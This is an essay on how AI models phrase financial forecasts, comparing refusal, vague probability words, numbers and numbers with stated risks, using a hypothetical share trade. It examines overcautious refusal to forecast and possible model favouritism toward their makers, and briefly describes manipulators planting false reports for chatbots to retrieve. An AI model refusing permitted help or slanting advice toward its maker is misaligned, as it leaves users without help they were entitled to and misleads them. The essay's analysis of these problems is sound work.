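Training against a simulated reader fails if real readers differ from it. If the simulated reader takes "likely" to mean 75%, the model will learn to write "likely" when it believes the chance is 75%. But the people in Collins and Mandel's experiment took the word to mean 63% on average, so some of them would pass up a good trade. The model may also learn phrases that lead the simulated reader to good forecasts but mean little to a person. Band and colleagues limited this risk by penalising the model for drifting too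 far from its earlier style. When they tested it with human readers, the error was 11.6 points, close to the 10.8 points with the simulated reader.

Even an accurate simulation of the average reader can't make one word convey the same chance to people who interpret it differently.

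## Competing views on how a model should phrase a prediction

Training can affect whether a model makes a prediction and how it phrases one, so a developer has to decide which response it wants. The model could decline to predict and refer the user to a professional, use words such as "probably", or give a number such as "70%" or a range. If it gives a number or range, it could also state the specific risks and the basis for the estimate.

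The Larkfield question shows how the four answers differ. The user is considering buying $10,000 of shares, which would gain 10% if the company meets its $500 million guidance and lose 20% if it misses. A large customer has postponed a $12 million delivery. Suppose the model's 70% estimate is sound.

### Declining to predict

> I can't predict whether Larkfield will meet its guidance or tell you whether to buy its shares. A licensed financial adviser can look at your circumstances and help you decide.

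People who think a model should decline to give a forecast reason that a forecast becomes advice once someone trades on it. Good advice depends on a person's finances, which a general chatbot usually doesn't know. The models' record gives this view some support, since a model that Turtel and colleagues trained on company filings did no better on revenue than a forecaster who always answers 50%. Declining also lowers the risk that a court will treat the developer as an unregistered adviser. OpenAI (2025) lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave.

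But a financial adviser doesn't know Larkfield's fourth-quarter revenue either. The adviser can judge whether the user can afford to lose $2,000, but the user didn't ask about that. If the adviser charged $200 for an hour, the fee would also be twice the trade's expected profit of $100. After the refusal, the user can still use management's published forecast or ask a chatbot that sounds surer.

Supporters can narrow the refusal so that the model withholds only its estimate of the chance. The model could still report the nine-month revenue and the postponed delivery, and calculate the break-even probability from the user's figures. This is far more useful than the sample reply, but it leaves the hardest step to the user, which makes sense only if the model's forecasts are no better than the user's. A developer has good reason to withhold its model's forecasts if it has never tested them,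 but much less if they have been well calibrated over a long period.

### Probability words alone

> Larkfield will probably meet its guidance. Sales have been solid this year, but a weak final quarter could still cause a miss.

Defenders of plain words think that giving a figure such as "70%" implies more knowledge than the model has. The "poets" among Sherman Kent's colleagues had the same objection to numbers. Defenders also argue that words suit conversation and are precise enough when a decision breaks even at a probability as low as 33.3%, because almost every reader takes "probably" to mean a higher chance than that.

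But a vague word doesn't show readers that the estimate is rough. One reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%, and both may think they received a clear answer. A range such as "between 60% and 80%" makes the roughness explicit. A vague word also makes the model hard to hold to account, because "probably" is defensible whether Larkfield succeeds or fails.

A developer could publish a scale that defines each probability word. Few users would look it up, and access to such a scale helped readers only a little in the Illinois experiment on climate reports. Printing the definition in the reply works better, but it also puts a number in the reply.

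### A number or a range

> Larkfield is likely (about 70%) to meet its guidance of $500 million. I think there is an 80% chance that full-year revenue will be between $490 million and $525 million.

The user can compare 70% with the break-even point of 66.7%, and the developer can score the forecast when the results come out. The range also shows how large a miss might be.

The revenue range and the chance of exceeding guidance in this reply have to be consistent. Suppose the model's uncertainty about revenue follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on $507.5 million. The 80% range extends $17.5 million, or 1.28 standard deviations, on each side, so one standard deviation is about $13.7 million. The guidance of $500 million is 0.55 standard deviations below the centre, so the chance of exceeding it is about 71%. A range of $485–515 million would imply a chance of only 50%, which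 is inconsistent with "70%".

Critics call numerical predictions falsely precise. GPT-4o gave the same confidence, 0.8, in more than a third of its answers about financial news, and a range can make even a poor forecast more persuasive. These are good reasons to test a model's numbers but weaker reasons to replace them with words, because a word like "probably" hides a bad estimate without improving it.

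Rounding removes most of the spurious precision with little loss of accuracy. If a model rounds each probability to the nearest ten points, its Brier score rises by an average of 0.1² ÷ 12, or about 0.0008, compared with an expected score of 0.21 for a sound 70% forecast. In the Larkfield trade, the worst case is that rounding turns a true 65% into 70% and the user buys at an expected loss of $50, or 0.5%. The loss is small because 65% is close to the break-even point. Overconfidence can cost the user more, with an expected loss of $350 if the model writes 70% when the true chance is 55%.

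### A number with its risks and basis

> I put the chance that Larkfield meets its guidance at about 70%, and the chance of a miss at 30%. It needs $140 million in the last quarter, after averaging $120 million in the first three. A large customer has postponed a $12 million delivery, which I have already factored into the 70%. I would raise my estimate to 80% if the delivery ships this year and lower it to 50% if the delivery slips into next year. I used the October results and have not seen the order book.

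A bare percentage doesn't show the user why the model chose it or when to stop relying on it. This reply does both. Its figures are also consistent if the model gives the delivery a two-thirds chance of shipping this year:

(2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 50%) = 70%

The user can plan with these figures. Buying now has an expected return of +4% if the delivery ships and −5% if it slips. Waiting for the news and buying only if the delivery ships returns 2.7% on average, compared with 1% for buying now, as long as the share price doesn't move before the user can buy.

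The extra text can make readers overconfident, as Steyvers and colleagues found with longer explanations. Readers might also count the same risk twice by seeing 70%, reading about the delivery and marking the forecast down to 60%. The sample reply guards against this with "already allows for this". Supporters would limit the reply to one or two risks for which the model has evidence, which also helps with the worry that it will invent plausible ones. None of the experiments on hedges and disclaimers tested this format on investors, so the argument for it depends mainly on what a user could do with each answer:

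| Answer | Compare it with the 66.7% break-even point | Revise it after news of the delivery | Check it against the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | No | No | No |
| Word alone | Only by guessing a number | Only by guessing | Only after giving the word a number |
| Number or range | Yes | Only by guessing | Yes |
| Number, risks and basis | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What developers ask of their models

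On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version rests on five values, with faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation. The other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and care includes following relevant professional norms.

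On the Larkfield question, honesty and agency favour a clear estimate that the user can weigh. But professional norms could favour more caution, since American brokers generally can't give the public a projection of a share's return.

The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, along with giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. It also ranks its rules by who can override them. An outline of the February 2025 version by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, includes two rules that matter here:

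- **"Provide information without giving regulated advice"** is a developer-level rule. A business that builds a product on the model can explicitly override it, but an ordinary user can't.
- **"Express uncertainty"** is a guideline, the weakest level. The context of a conversation can override it, even if nobody mentions it.

Under this ranking, a brokerage could turn off the limit on regulated advice in its own app, and a user's preference for short answers might be enough to remove a hedge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged in the new version and that guidelines are still weak defaults. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

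OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right answer and put a confident wrong answer last. That ranking is sensible for settled facts, such as the capital of Peru, but forecasts need separate treatment. If Larkfield met its guidance, the ranking would place "will meet its guidance" above "70%", even though 70% was the better forecast.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, which is close to calibration, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which is faithful hedging. It also asks the model to acknowledge what it doesn't know. These requests don't guarantee reader calibration. The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and it describes good advice as frank, tailored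 to the person and free of defensive caution. Advice about shares fits the publisher's exclusion in American law least well when it is tailored to the person.

The companies' usage policies are written for the people and businesses that use the models. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 treats investment advice as a high-risk use. A business that offers such advice to consumers through Claude must have a qualified professional review it and disclose the use of AI. Under either policy, the professional could approve any of the four phrasings.

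### How closely models follow the rules

A published rule is evidence of what a developer wants, but the model may not follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often models followed the earlier Spec. They tested models on 596 short conversations, each with a description of what would count as following the Spec. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

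The conversations cover 225 clauses, with fewer than three conversations for each, so the overall score is weak evidence about any one clause. Most of the conversations are simple everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and also did the grading. The researchers checked the scoring instructions against human judgements, but a grader might still give higher scores to replies that resemble its own.

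*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models, found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average but scored lower on the rule about regulated advice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules. Both models are old, and the figures measure adherence to different rules, so they don't show which company's model behaved better. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* concludes that evidence about adherence still has significant gaps. For financial forecasts, the most direct test would be to save a model's replies to questions like Larkfield's and compare the uncertainty they expressed with the outcomes.

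### A user who wants one word

Suppose a user writes, "Will Larkfield meet its guidance? One word." "Yes" is more likely to be right than "no", but the user can't tell from it whether the model puts the chance at 51% or 99%. Refusing with "No" would be worse, because the user would read it as a forecast that Larkfield will miss its guidance. "Probably" fits the one-word limit, and so does "70%", which is shorter and more precise.

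The fourth answer doesn't fit in one word. If the model adds a sentence about the postponed delivery, it disobeys the user and would score lower on strict tests of instruction-following. In one of Guo and Wolfe's test cases, a chatbot must reply with a single haiku, and it fails if it writes more, even when the user asks for three. A developer that values the warning could let the model give its one word and then state the main risk in a separate sentence, but it would have to accept a lower score on such tests.

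When a user insists on a yes or no, the right answer depends on the question. If Larkfield has a 60% chance of meeting its guidance, "yes" is the better answer to "Will Larkfield meet its guidance?" but "no" is the better answer to "Does this trade make money on average?" A user who asks the first question to decide whether to make the trade will lose money on average by following a correct answer. This is a good reason to give the percentage even when the user asks for a yes or no.

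### A user who is about to borrow

Suppose the user has $10,000 in savings and plans to borrow another $10,000 for three months at 8% a year, which comes to $200 in interest. If Larkfield meets its guidance, the $20,000 of shares gain $2,000 and the user makes $1,800. If Larkfield misses, the user loses $4,200, or 42% of their savings.

expected profit = (0.7 × $1,800) − (0.3 × $4,200) = $0

On average, the user's own money earns $100 and the borrowed money loses $100. Borrowing raises the break-even probability from 66.7% to 70% for the whole purchase, and to 73.3% for the borrowed half.

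The chance that Larkfield succeeds is still 70%, so the model shouldn't lower its forecast to discourage the loan. That would be dishonest and would mislead the user about everything else that depends on the figure. It would be better to warn the user by showing the arithmetic. A reply in any of the first three styles could omit it, and even a reply in the fourth would omit it if the model listed only risks to Larkfield's revenue.

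The new Model Spec fits this approach. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked and to help them reflect, but not to treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as their decision. Here the model can show the user the $4,200 loss, ask whether they could still repay the loan after losing that much, and leave the choice to them.

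The case for referring the user to a professional is strongest when the user borrows the whole stake, because their other debts and income then matter more than pump sales. Such a user has no savings to absorb the loss, and a forecast that is wrong three times in ten could leave them with a debt they can't pay. A useful referral would come after the forecast and the arithmetic, and would explain what the adviser needs to look at.

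### A forecast no better than the market price

A model may be unable to improve on the market's forecast. In the earlier example, that forecast is 66.7%, so buying the shares would then have an expected return of zero.

If the model writes "about 67%" without saying that the figure comes from the market, the user may count the market's forecast twice. Suppose the user starts at even odds and treats the market and the model as independent evidence. Each gives odds of 2 to 1, so the user multiplies them and gets 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The trade then seems to offer an expected return of +4%, but the expected return is still zero because both figures are the same forecast.

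"Probably" hides the problem completely, since it is a fair description of both 67% and 80%. Declining prevents the double counting but also withholds the market's forecast, which many users wouldn't know how to calculate. The fourth answer works best because it includes the basis:

> Based on your figures, the share price implies a chance of about 67%. I have found nothing that would justify a different estimate, so I see no expected profit in buying.

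A model can rarely give such a clear number for a share price. When it can't, it should say so, and it can add that it has no reason to think the price is too low.

### The same forecast for thousands of users

Suppose 10,000 people ask about Larkfield on the same day, and each buys $10,000 of shares because the model puts the chance at 70%. Together they spend $100 million. Their buying would probably raise the price, and the trade can't survive much of an increase. At a 70% chance of success, a share that costs $100 today is worth:

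(0.7 × $110) + (0.3 × $80) = $101

A one-dollar rise in the share price removes the whole expected profit, so "buy" becomes bad advice for later buyers even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated and Larkfield's chance of meeting its guidance hasn't changed. This favours forecasting the revenue without recommending a trade. If the user asks about the trade, the reply should include the share price the answer is based on.

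If all the buyers managed to buy at $100 and Larkfield missed, they would together lose $20 million on the same day. A human adviser who makes the same mistake reaches far fewer people. Anthropic's constitution notes more generally that copies of a model make highly correlated choices and that consistent mistakes compound.

A vague word like "probably" would make readers' trades less uniform, because some would take it to mean 60% and not trade. But it would do this by misinforming people, and chance would decide who lost money. Deliberately giving different users different percentages has the same defect. When the evidence is thin, giving a wide range is an honest way to discourage large bets.

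A forecast that moves this much money would also attract manipulators. Someone who owned Larkfield shares could publish false reports of new orders, wait for chatbots to find them, and sell to users who buy because of the resulting forecasts. Naming the source of each important fact gives at least some users a chance to notice the false reports.

### A model asked about its own maker

Before Anthropic's initial public offering, journalists gave the company's filing to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked whether an investor should buy. *Claude says Anthropic's IPO is a buy. ChatGPT disagrees* (Kay and Scribner, 2026) reports that the model had to answer within two sentences, beginning with yes or no and giving three reasons drawn only from the filing. It answered yes, "at a sensible price", and cited revenue growth, an operating profit and a large cash reserve. It also disclosed that Anthropic had made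 it and asked readers to "weigh my view with that conflict in mind". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, given the same filing and prompt, did not recommend the shares.

Claude has a conflict of interest because Anthropic, which trains it, benefits if investors want the stock. OpenAI's model has one too, since the filing lists OpenAI as one of Anthropic's main direct competitors. Kay and Scribner report no similar disclosure from that model. Each model may have favoured its maker, but the answers could also differ because one model is more cautious. A better test would give each model many filings, some with the companies' names swapped, and count how often the recommendation changed.

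Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, although it may consider the harm its own conduct could cause the company. That is the right aim, but users can't tell from a single reply whether Claude meets it. Disclosure may not help much, since it made almost no difference in Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment.

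The model's yes contained little information, because whether shares are a good purchase depends on the price, and the filing left the price range blank. Almost any healthy company is a good purchase "at a sensible price." Without a price, the model couldn't have calculated a break-even probability or an expected return. An honest answer would have been that the document didn't settle the question, but the model had to answer yes or no.

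Claude was more useful when the journalists asked for the most worrying risk factor. It picked the computing bills that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, including a lease of about $125 billion that the company can't cancel. It also said that much of the risk factors section was boilerplate. Readers can look up the lease and decide how much it matters without trusting Claude's judgement of its maker.

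It is less clear whether Claude speaks for Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would offer shares, or solicit offers to buy them, only in accordance with the registration rules. American law restricts written offers outside the prospectus while an offering is under way. If a chatbot's "yes" counted as the company's own statement, a regulator could ask whether that answer was such an offer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* suggests that it could count as the company's statement, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer about the airline's own policy.

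Anthropic could answer that the journalists chose the question and the format, that no executive approved the reply, and that its formal statement to investors is the prospectus. Those are reasonable points, but they don't make the risk go away, and a line such as "I don't speak for Anthropic" wouldn't settle the matter any more than "this is not financial advice" settles whether a developer is an adviser. A cautious developer would therefore have its model decline to recommend its maker's shares while still answering factual questions about them:

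> Anthropic made me, so I won't recommend for or against buying its shares. This version of the filing gives no price, so I can't estimate your return. It states that a company organised by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. It also lists a lease of about $125 billion that Anthropic can't cancel.

The cover pages of Anthropic's prospectus confirm the voting figure and the missing price. Even this reply could be biased, because a model's choice of facts can favour its maker. An investor can reduce that risk by asking a model from a company that doesn't compete with Anthropic the same question, and by asking both models for page numbers.
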